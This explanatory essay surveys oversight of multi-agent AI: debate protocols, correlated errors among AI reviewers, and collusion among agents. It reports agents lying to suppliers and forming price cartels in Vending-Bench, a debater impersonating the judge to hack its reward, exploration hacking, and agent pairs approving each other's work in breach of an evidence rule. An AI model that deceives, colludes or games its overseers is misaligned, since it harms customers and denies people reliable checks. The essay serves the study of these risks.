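Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception or power-seeking, but Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less than earlier models had. It also made much less money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model describes a similar trade-off. Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 when working as an agent, but more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic's other safeguards closed this gap in practice. Dropping the training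 against adversarial agents might explain the greater vulnerability, but so might other differences between the two models.

The misconduct then returned with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how the model lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing quote and planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies. In an Arena match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to initiate price collusion. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 later set a Vending-Bench record while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. Unless Anthropic had brought back the training it left out of Opus 4.8, something else must have produced the same conduct in these models.

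Agents can make money in the Arena while quoting real prices and paying refunds. GPT-5.5 did both and earned more there than Opus 4.7, although it too took part in cartels.

The cartels suggest that competitive training may not prevent collusion. A cartel is a form of cooperation, and models that were tough on suppliers and customers still worked with their rivals. An agent whose goal is to win will cooperate whenever doing so helps it win, including at the buyers' expense.

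### What each kind of reward encourages

In a setup between full cooperation and open competition, developers could give several agents a shared task and reward each according to how much it seems to have contributed. Anderson calls this relative-performance training. It addresses the credit assignment problem, but it also gives agents a reason to look useful.

Suppose the writer and the reviewer together produce work worth 12 points to the engineer, and a grader divides the points according to how much each appears to have contributed. Each agent then has time either to improve the software, which adds 3 points to the total, or to make its own contribution look twice as large. If both improve the software, the total is 18 and each gets 9. If only one does, the total is 15, and the agent that promoted itself gets 10 while the other gets 5. If both promote themselves, each gets 6. Self-promotion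 therefore earns an agent more points whatever the other agent does. The engineer ends up with worse software and a misleading record of who did what.

| Training | What earns reward | Failures it encourages | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully cooperative** | The shared result | Deference to other agents, large-scale collusion, messages that people cannot easily read | OpenAI's review of its training runs |
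| **Relative-performance** | Apparent contribution to a shared result | Free-riding, false claims of credit, concealed work | Anderson's prediction |
| **Competitive** | Success against other agents | Conflict, exploitation, attempts to gain power over others, resistance to correction | Misconduct in Vending-Bench Arena |

Agents trained to cooperate under limits on text or turns may develop a private shorthand to save space, which would make their messages hard to read. Agents trained to compete may learn not to let rivals talk them out of their goals, and this may also make them harder for their own principals to redirect.

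The engineer would probably notice the competitive failures sooner, because a customer who never gets a refund will complain. When a deployer obeys a message it should have questioned, nobody complains unless the release goes wrong.

Anderson doubts that developers can keep whichever kind of training is most useful and add another model to penalise bad behaviour, because as long as the behaviour raises an agent's reward, training will also favour subtler versions that the grader misses, or agents that collude to hide it. OpenAI also plans to change what it rewards, using expanded graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent trained this way might have gone back to its user when it found two others rewriting the same program.

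The engineer needs her agents to cooperate only within the limits of each one's authority. Her deployer should accept the writer's note that a file was renamed, but refuse the writer's request to skip the tests. Training can teach this only if it includes both kinds of message and rewards the agent for telling them apart. The deployer also needs a way to check who approved a request, because the writer could falsely claim that the engineer agreed to skip the tests.

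## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

The engineer could also let two agents argue and judge the debate herself. Suppose the writer submits a change of several thousand lines that she has no time to read. The reviewer objects that one function returns a wrong value. The writer traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to an outside library. The writer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the company's servers run a different version. The engineer can look up the version in a minute and settle the dispute without understanding the rest of the code.

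In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less capable judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method as a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) is a later example of research on the method.

### The rules of the game

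The basic game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

The judge might be told to choose the debater who made the most useful true statement. The debaters may give the same answer, and neither is assigned to lie. After training, developers can skip the debate and use only the answer.

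Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They follow this one line of argument until one of them has no answer left, without discussing beaches or prices. If both debaters are strong, that line is evidence about the other possible lines of argument, much as an amateur can learn something about which of two Go professionals is better from a single game between them.

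The proposal depends on the assumption that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, and the answer may vary by subject.

### A bill with 1,024 charges

Suppose two debaters, usually called Alice and Bob, disagree about the total of a cloud bill with 1,024 charges. The true total is $50,000, and Alice says it is $50,700. The judge asks her for the totals of the first and second halves and checks that they add up to $50,700. Since Alice's total is wrong, at least one of these two figures must be wrong too. Bob names a wrong one, Alice splits that half in two, and they repeat the process.

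| Round | Charges in dispute | Alice's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 1,024 | $50,700 | $50,000 |
| 1 | 513 to 1,024 | $26,700 | $26,000 |
| 2 | 513 to 768 | $13,200 | $12,500 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 10 | 600 | $740 | $40 |

Ten halvings reduce 1,024 charges to one. The judge looks up charge 600, sees $40, and Bob wins. She has done ten small additions and read one line, whereas adding up the bill herself would have taken 1,023 additions. The judge saves more work on longer bills, since a billion charges would need only 30 rounds. If Alice had told the truth throughout, every path would have ended at a correct charge and Bob could not have won.

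Irving and colleagues prove that for every question in PSPACE, there is a debate in which perfect play leads to the right answer and the judge does only a manageable amount of work. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. In both cases, "manageable" means that the amount grows polynomially with the length of the question, for example with its square or cube. Computer scientists believe that a judge who worked alone, or who checked the answer of a single agent, could handle far fewer questions.

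The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, even if this takes unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistakes in her small part. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy, because no real system plays perfectly and people are not error-free algorithms.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob won because he could add up each half and see which figure was false. Suppose instead that he knows the true total from a bank statement but has no time to read the separate charges. He is sure that Alice is wrong, but has to guess in each round which half contains the error. If she has falsified a single charge, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. Otherwise, the judge checks a correct charge and Alice wins.

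An honest debater cannot point out the flaw in an obfuscated argument, because finding it would take more computation than either debater can manage. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can often build such arguments, but they had no remedy.

For example, Alice might claim that the product of two very large primes is itself prime. Bob can use a fast test to find out that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice then divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that each interval contains no factors. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. To identify which, he would have to factor the number, and RSA encryption relies on this being difficult for its security.

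The judge cannot side with Bob every time he claims there is a flaw somewhere. A dishonest Bob could say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge could not tell the two cases apart.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proposed an early remedy, which guarantees that the debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing power. But the debaters must write out the full argument in a form that people could check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the engineer's writer would have to document how and why every piece of its code works, which loses much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

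### Estimating where the flaw might be

In prover-estimator debate, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to state how probable each subclaim is, not find the flaw. Alice then picks a subclaim she thinks Bob has misjudged, says whether his probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. Her reward increases with the size of Bob's error, but only if she is right about its direction. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim.

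Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say that her main claim is false and give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more subclaims in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point, so she gains almost nothing by hiding it.

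Unfortunately, Bob can use the same tactic against a correct argument. If the main claim needs all ten subclaims to be true, he can take a few points off each and leave an honest Alice with no large error to expose. She needs an argument that can survive small doubts about its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. A step in the argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε:

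probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

If a claim depends on ten subclaims that must all be true, *ρ* is 10. If the claim is that most studies support a certain drug, and two thirds of them do, then a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong to overturn it. Here *ρ* is 4, however many studies there are.

If Alice is right, has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim, she can win whatever Bob does. If she is wrong, Bob has a strategy that keeps her reward low even when her argument is unstable. This second guarantee only holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with some lies. Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that it exists using a procedure that nobody could run, because each step requires the true answers. Bob's strategy takes only moderately more computation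 than Alice's, but the proof doesn't establish whether training would find it. The July 2026 version of their paper corrects an error in the original theorem that was caused by an earlier definition of stability.

### Choosing what to check at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) obtains stronger guarantees for the same class of problems with a simpler game. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive, meaning that errors in too few subclaims would overturn it, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate moves to that subclaim. He doesn't need to know which subclaims are true.

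For example, Alice might defend a statistical assumption by saying that 66 of 99 published papers support it, when a majority would be enough. If a majority does not support it, she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66, so Bob has about a one in four chance of finding a false subclaim if he checks one at random. If she says that only 50 papers support it, one false subclaim is enough to change the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let him reject that argument as too sensitive.

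Each further level of subclaims reduces his chance of catching a lie. With sensitivity *ρ* at each of *d* levels, the chance is at least:

1 / *ρ*ᵈ

For a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64. Bob can make up for the low odds by repeating the debate. If Alice is lying, her chance of winning 190 debates in a row on the same question is at most about 5%. Checking everything would require going through 99 × 99 × 99 claims, nearly a million.

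The guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can ask people questions but cannot use knowledge of how they reach their answers. They therefore call their protocol instance-optimal.

It would not help Bob with the cloud bill. The total is correct only if both halves are, so the sensitivity is 2 in each of ten rounds, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. If Bob cannot add up the charges, he has the same poor odds as before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could settle precise mathematical steps with machine-checked proofs and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

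An honest Alice must also be able to answer her own subclaims, and the proofs assume that the human's answer in the last round is correct. Researchers can learn how often people answer correctly only by testing them.

### How people and models judge debates

The first experiment, by Irving and colleagues, used an image classifier as the judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. Later experiments used text. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. The same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate did not reliably beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had no such information advantage.

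In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) reported five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Judges first chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. For comparison, other judges saw a "consultancy", in which a single model argued for one of the statements.

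About half of the human judges held a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. The researchers did not give the model judges in the table any initial belief. The *p*-value, corrected for multiple tests, is the probability of a change at least this large if the method had no effect.

| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
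| **People** | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| **People** | Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| **People** | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| **Groups of people** | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |
| **GPT-5.2** | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| **Gemma-3-4B** | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

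People's accuracy improved by 16 percentage points after a debate but did not improve after a consultancy. Across the debate and group discussion experiments, 61.3% of individual answers after the debate were correct, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of at least 75. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, but adding up separate votes did.

These gains are less impressive than they look. Guessing between two statements gives 50% accuracy. The percentages for debate are consistent with 53 of 92 judges ending up right, and guessing would do at least that well about one time in eleven. Debate seems mostly to have helped judges make up for low initial accuracy. The consultancy judges started ten points higher and so had less room to improve, and Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy with human judges. They suggest that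 the benefit carries over to related questions, but the increase there could easily be due to chance.

The model judges probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn. This does not explain why some of them got worse. Carro and colleagues propose that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to the debaters, and Gemma-3-4B too weak to assess their arguments. Carro and colleagues did not deliberately vary this gap, and people differ from models in other ways.

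Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to hold true or false general beliefs. Among judges assigned false beliefs, accuracy after the debate fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were asked to answer from an assigned point of view, so a judge that ignored the debate may only have been following that instruction.

Models on a panel did not reliably correct one another. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge that was the only one with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge that was the only one with the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, lone judges were more likely to switch to the right answer than to give it up, though with three judges the difference between the two kinds of panel could be due to chance.

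### Whether the debaters really compete

Debate assumes that each debater is trying to beat the other. Competing agents formed cartels in Vending-Bench Arena, and two debaters might conceivably collude too. Collusion is harder for debaters than for sellers in a cartel because debaters divide a fixed total. If Alice receives *r* points, Bob receives 1 − *r*, so no deal can raise both scores. Irving and colleagues warn that if both debaters were rewarded when both seemed honest, they could collude by making false statements that agree with one another.

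In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether these rewards can overcome instructions to mislead the judge. They trained a Gemini model to play both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. A weaker model judged whether Alice's final answers were correct. In one version, they prompted Alice to give a wrong answer and Bob to lead the judge to the wrong verdict, including by defending Alice's errors.

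At first, both Alice and Bob followed the instruction, and Bob sometimes accepted plainly flawed mathematics. During training, Alice stopped following it and began to solve the problems, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as in debates without the instruction. Bob learned to attack her, but when the researchers weakened the judge further, he often did so by inventing errors, which the judge tended to believe.

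Competition made the debaters oppose each other, but it did not make Bob honest. In another version, the prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, but the rewards overrode this instruction. Because he earned points only when Alice lost, he had almost stopped conceding by the end.

Bob's criticism still helped the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained Alice without a critic, she learned to write comments in her solutions that impersonated the judge. Her reward rose while her accuracy fell, an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the task was meant to achieve. With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with Bob, 72.6% without him, and 77.3% when the researchers based her reward on the true answers.

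This result depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words for Bob's criticism. Without a limit, he wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will end this way unless developers restrict the players. They report that Wells and colleagues also saw accuracy rise in a similar experiment while the critic learned to exploit the judge.

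Prompting debaters to cooperate against a judge is a weak test of whether they will do so. A model may drop an instruction within a few training steps but keep a goal from earlier training, a case Kenton and colleagues have not tested. Agents could also escape the zero-sum structure of debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debater capable enough to hack the software that runs the debate, so that both sides win from then on.

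### What the judge learns from a won debate

Suppose Alice wins the dispute over the cloud bill because the last charge matches her figure. The judge has learned that Bob did not lead the judge to an error. The judge can conclude that the total is right only if Bob was able to find an error and was trying to. If he could only guess, Alice's win is very weak evidence that the total is right. In the three-level example with a sensitivity of 4, a lying Alice could win as many as 63 out of 64 debates against a guessing Bob.

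If Alice loses, the judge knows that at least one of her figures was false. The total could still be right, because she may have overstated one half and understated the other by the same amount. Under the newer protocols, Alice can also lose with a true claim if her argument is too sensitive. The judge should then treat the question as open.

A judge who sees only the last claim may also miss errors in how the claims fit together. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a debater who uses a word in different senses in two subclaims. Each subclaim is true in its own sense, but the conclusion does not follow. Prover-estimator debate does not guard against this.

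The engineer would be safest relying on a verdict that depends on something she can look up, such as a library's version. If she has to judge which of two agents sounds more convincing on a subject she doesn't know, she is in the same position as the people in Carro and colleagues' experiments, who were right 58% of the time. She could ask several colleagues to judge separately and give more weight to the confident ones.

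### What a safety claim would require

Developers would use debate mainly for training, where the results of a great many debates matter more than any single verdict. Buhl and colleagues set out what would have to be true before such training could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. They imagine an agent that does AI research in a data centre without an outside connection. The company resets the data centre after each job. The agent might sabotage the research, for instance by reporting false results. To rule this out, the company would need to defend four claims:

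1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters that play this well give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the agent is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The first claim fails if the debaters avoid certain strong arguments during training, so that training never rewards those arguments. This behavior, which researchers call exploration hacking, would let debaters cooperate without any agreement about points. If both copies of a model hold back the same counterargument, neither loses to it, and the scores look normal. One possible test is to keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed. If Alice's reward hardly falls, she was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues do not yet know how to get a reliable guarantee, and consider this a major gap.

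For the second claim, the company needs a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and Li and colleagues' work makes this more plausible for problems with low sensitivity. It also needs judges without systematic errors. Random mistakes average out over many debates, but training would teach the agent to exploit any bias that most judges share. Because people could not judge so many debates, the company would probably use a model to imitate human judges, and it would have to show that this model was accurate and not colluding with the agent.

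The company could support the third claim by continuing to train the agent through debate while it works. Errors would then have little time to accumulate before the next correction.

The fourth claim depends on how much harm a few errors can do. An agent that errs in one action out of 1,000 and takes 20,000 actions between corrections will make about 20 errors. Buhl and colleagues assume that the agent places each error where it does the most damage. If successful sabotage takes 200 such errors, the company has a good margin of safety, provided the agent can't coordinate with other copies of itself or carry plans across resets. If a single error is enough, debate training cannot support the claim, however sound the rest of the argument is.

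Buhl and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the argument was not strong given the techniques available at the time. Their data centre is also an easier case than the engineer's team. The research agent can affect the outside world only through the papers it sends out, which the company checks with further debates, whereas a single bad release by her deployer might harm every customer.

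## Can AI reviewers be relied on to check other AI systems?

A debate needs a human judge, and the engineer can't judge every release, so she could let AI reviewers approve changes on their own. One argument for this is that several reviewers examining the same change will rarely all miss the same fault. Another is that a reviewer competing with the writer has no reason to cover for it. Either argument can fail while the other holds. Honest reviewers may share a blind spot, and reviewers that notice a fault may gain by keeping quiet.

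### Three reviewers and 1,000 faults

Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of faults, and one reviewer's misses are unrelated to another's. The chance that all three miss a given fault is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If a single objection is enough to stop a release, one fault in 1,000 gets past all three reviewers. The engineer may not want such a strict rule, because if each reviewer also objects to 5% of sound changes, the three together will hold up about 14% of them. If she goes by majority vote instead, 28 of the 1,000 faults get through.

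Now suppose 50 of the 1,000 faults are invisible to every reviewer, perhaps because they involve a library that changed after the models were trained. Each reviewer still misses 100 faults: those 50 and another 50 of the remaining 950. The chance that all three miss a given visible fault is (50/950)³, or about 1 in 6,900, so together they miss all 50 invisible faults and almost none of the visible ones. That is about 5% of all faults, 50 times as many as before, although no single reviewer has become worse. A fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would not help.

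*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) applies this reasoning to code. A reviewer that sees only the code has nothing to compare it with. If the writer misunderstood what the engineer wanted, a reviewer with similar training may find the result sensible. A written specification would give the reviewer something to check the code against.

### How often models make the same mistake

Reid and colleagues' figure of 60% agreement between models that are both wrong comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). Each question in that test had three wrong answers, so models that guessed among them would have agreed 33% of the time. In a second test, where most questions had nine wrong answers, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies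 had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend. It also reports that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after adjusting for those models' accuracy.

A standard formula converts shared errors into an effective number of independent judges. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, which is 0 when their errors are unrelated and 1 when they always err together, then:

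effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, which would be expected on fewer than one item if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time.

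Some of these shared errors may be defensible, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. But Kohli got a similar result, 2.0 effective judges, when the models had to pick the better of two responses.

Newer models do no better on this measure. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested judges on 400 pairs of responses. The three-company panel consisted of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

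| Panel | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five small open-weight models** | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| **Three frontier models from three companies** | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| **Six frontier models, three of them from Google** | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| **The six frontier and five open-weight models** | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The judges on the three-company panel made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, but the panel was still the most accurate. The engineer therefore shouldn't choose reviewers by their independence alone, because a weak reviewer's mistakes can differ from the others' just because it makes many more of them. She can use the correlation to judge how much extra confidence the reviewers' agreement justifies, which for these three models is very little.

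A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

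All these tests used questions with fixed answers. Reviewing is more open-ended, since a reviewer must decide what to look at. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated AI and human reviewers' criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Individually, the AI reviewers did well. The scientists judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those from the best human reviewer of each paper.

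The AI reviewers also repeated one another. The researchers paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism from another. Two AI reviewers made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two people. Part of this gap comes from the length of the reviews, since the AI reviewers listed about four criticisms each and the people about nine. Two identical lists would match in 25% of pairs if they had four criticisms each, but in only 11% if they had nine. Relative to these maximums, the AI reviewers still overlapped far more. Together, the three AI reviewers raised fewer than half of the points that people raised.

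### Identical choices and ignored facts

Anthropic saw similar behaviour in agents that were building things. In an early version of its fantasy game experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When the company asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that could compile itself. Agents with similar projects then ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

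Choosing the same name is harmless, and it doesn't prove that the agents would overlook the same bug. Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. The engineer can add some variety herself by giving one reviewer the specification, another the test results and a third the record of past failures.

Reviewers who know different things must then share what they know. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss choices such as whom to hire or which property to buy, then vote, and most models ignored the facts that should have decided the question. Anthropic notes that human groups fail in the same way, because members never mention what only they know or drop it once the others seem to agree. If the only reviewer to object is the one with access to the record of past failures, the others may talk it out of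 the objection. It would be safer for each reviewer to submit a verdict before reading the others', and for one well-supported objection to stop the release whatever the vote.

### An evidence rule that no agent could satisfy

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026), Shi, Zhang and Yang of Stanford and Georgia Tech tested what happens when agents repeatedly check each other's work. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, pairs of agents worked through ten tasks in a row, such as testing Python code, querying a database or extracting data. The researchers used ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini-3.7-Flash, Qwen-3.8-27B and a DeepSeek model.

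After each task, the two agents exchanged messages, and each accepted or rejected the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only if it had seen the complete log of what its partner did. The logs averaged 5,289 characters, but an agent could send at most 200 characters per message and 1,000 per task, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything.

The reward favoured accepting work over rejecting it. The pair shared points for each verdict that matched the true quality of the work, and the agents solved between 85% and 94% of the tasks correctly. At 10 points per matching verdict and 90% correct work, a pair that always accepts earns an average of 18 points per task, compared with 2 for a pair that always rejects.

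In 94% of the sequences, both agents accepted without the required evidence at least once. They did so in 66% of all rounds, and in 79% of sequences it became a lasting habit. The models got there in different ways:

- Gemini-3.7-Flash agents openly agreed to accept each other's work in 90% of trials.
- With GPT-5.6-Luna, one agent usually accepted first, and the other followed once it saw the reward.
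- Claude Opus 4.6 agents mostly reached the same decision separately, without discussing it.

One Qwen agent wrote in its reasoning that the rule required it to reject, but that it would treat the rule as a guideline and accept in order to gain more.

### Whether the agents approved bad work

The 94% figure measures violations of the evidence rule, not the share of bad work that got through. If 90% of the work was correct and the agents accepted it without regard to quality, only about one in ten of the approvals that broke the rule endorsed a faulty result.

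The agents also seem to have been aiming for correct verdicts. Rzeczpospolita reports that when the researchers rewarded acceptance regardless of the work's quality, the joint approval rate for Gemini-3.7-Flash fell from 72% to zero. Agents aiming only for points would have accepted every time. The agents in the study may have relaxed the rule because it seemed to prevent a correct verdict.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used the same setting with three other models, and its results support this reading. Once pairs had formed the habit of accepting work without the log, Cahyono told them that complete logs could now be sent and planted faults in one agent's work. The partners accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, so the agents would still reject bad work when they could see the evidence. This result doesn't show how many planted faults they would have accepted from a 200-character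 summary, which is what the engineer most needs to know.

The approvals would still mislead her, because she would take "accepted" to mean that somebody had read the full log. If reviewers accept nearly everything, the work they approve contains about as many faults as unreviewed work. That false assurance harms her, so the word "collusion" fits if she relies on it. But whoever wrote the rule shares the blame, because the agents could only accept or reject, not report that the rule couldn't be followed.

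Cahyono considers it a reasonable adaptation that pairs of models began approving each other's work without the log, but he is more worried that they continued after the rewards stopped. Even when he told pairs that the rewards had ended and the rule still applied, they did this in 56% of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Pairs that had never received a reward never did it. An unexplained 10-point penalty for each improper acceptance had no significant effect. When a message named the violation, the rate fell to 19% for GPT-6-Luna but stayed above 80% for the other two.

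### Drexler's conditions for collusion

The experiment used two agents with a shared reward and a long common history, which is close to the worst case for mutual checking. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that designers can avoid such conditions. In his view, even systems far more capable than people, none of which we could trust individually, could check one another if they differed enough in training, information and role. He adapted the argument in a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which lists what helps and hinders collusion:

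| | Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of systems** | Few | Many |
| **If one system defects** | The rest can still succeed | The whole scheme fails |
| **Histories and goals** | Similar | Different or opposed |
| **Communication** | Free | Through limited channels |
| **Decisions** | Repeated, with visible actions | Single, hard to observe |
| **Knowledge of the situation** | Shared | Not shared |

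Drexler adds that good engineering tends to produce the right-hand column anyway. A designer who wants reliable answers will ask several different systems for proposals and let various critics attack the proposals, and any one critic might expose a deception. Using a fixed model that starts each problem afresh gives more stable results and leaves the systems no history on which to build trust.

Cahyono's results support the point about history. When he erased both agents' memory and stopped the reward, the improper approvals ended in every pair. Erasing only part of the memory usually did not end them. He also replaced one agent in each pair with a copy that had no memory. As long as no rewards were given, the new agent never accepted without the log, so the pair never jointly approved anything, even though the original agent kept accepting.

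One drawback of limiting communication was that it kept honest agents from showing their evidence. A designer who restricts what reviewers can say to each other must therefore give them another way to inspect the work, such as direct access to the log.

Drexler was writing about systems that answer questions, with inputs that people control. Many current agents don't fit that description. The engineer's agents keep a memory of earlier work, share files and interact every day. She could give her reviewers no memory of past releases, but then they would also lack information about which mistakes the writer tends to repeat.

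The main objection is that AI reviewers that differ on paper may still behave alike. Suppose a deception fails if any of ten reviewers reports it, and each has a 90% chance of staying silent. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If they reason alike and so all make the same decision, it remains 90%. Independence therefore matters as much in whether reviewers report honestly as in how well they detect problems, and models trained on much of the same text may not be independent in either respect.

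Some critics go further and argue that highly capable systems could cooperate without exchanging messages, because each could predict how the others would reason. The systems would not need to share goals, as long as each did better by cooperating than by exposing the others. Drexler rejects the claim that such collusion is inevitable, and his argument requires only that it be hard to sustain. Today's experiments can't settle the question for systems much more capable than any that exist, but they show that current agents sometimes arrive at the same violation separately, as the Claude Opus 4.6 pairs did.

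### Reviewers from other model families

It is worthwhile to have a different model review an answer than the one that wrote it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images and found that they were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even though they weren't told whose it was. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues compared 37 models on nine kinds of problem. They measured the gain from checking as the difference in accuracy between the answers a checker accepted and all of the solver's answers. If a solver is right 70% of the time and 85% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 15 points. The gains were largest when the solver and checker came from different model families and smallest when a model checked itself.

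Using a reviewer from a different company may help less among the most capable models. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between those from Google. A checker from another model family can still be better than the solver's own copy, even if it misses many of the same faults.

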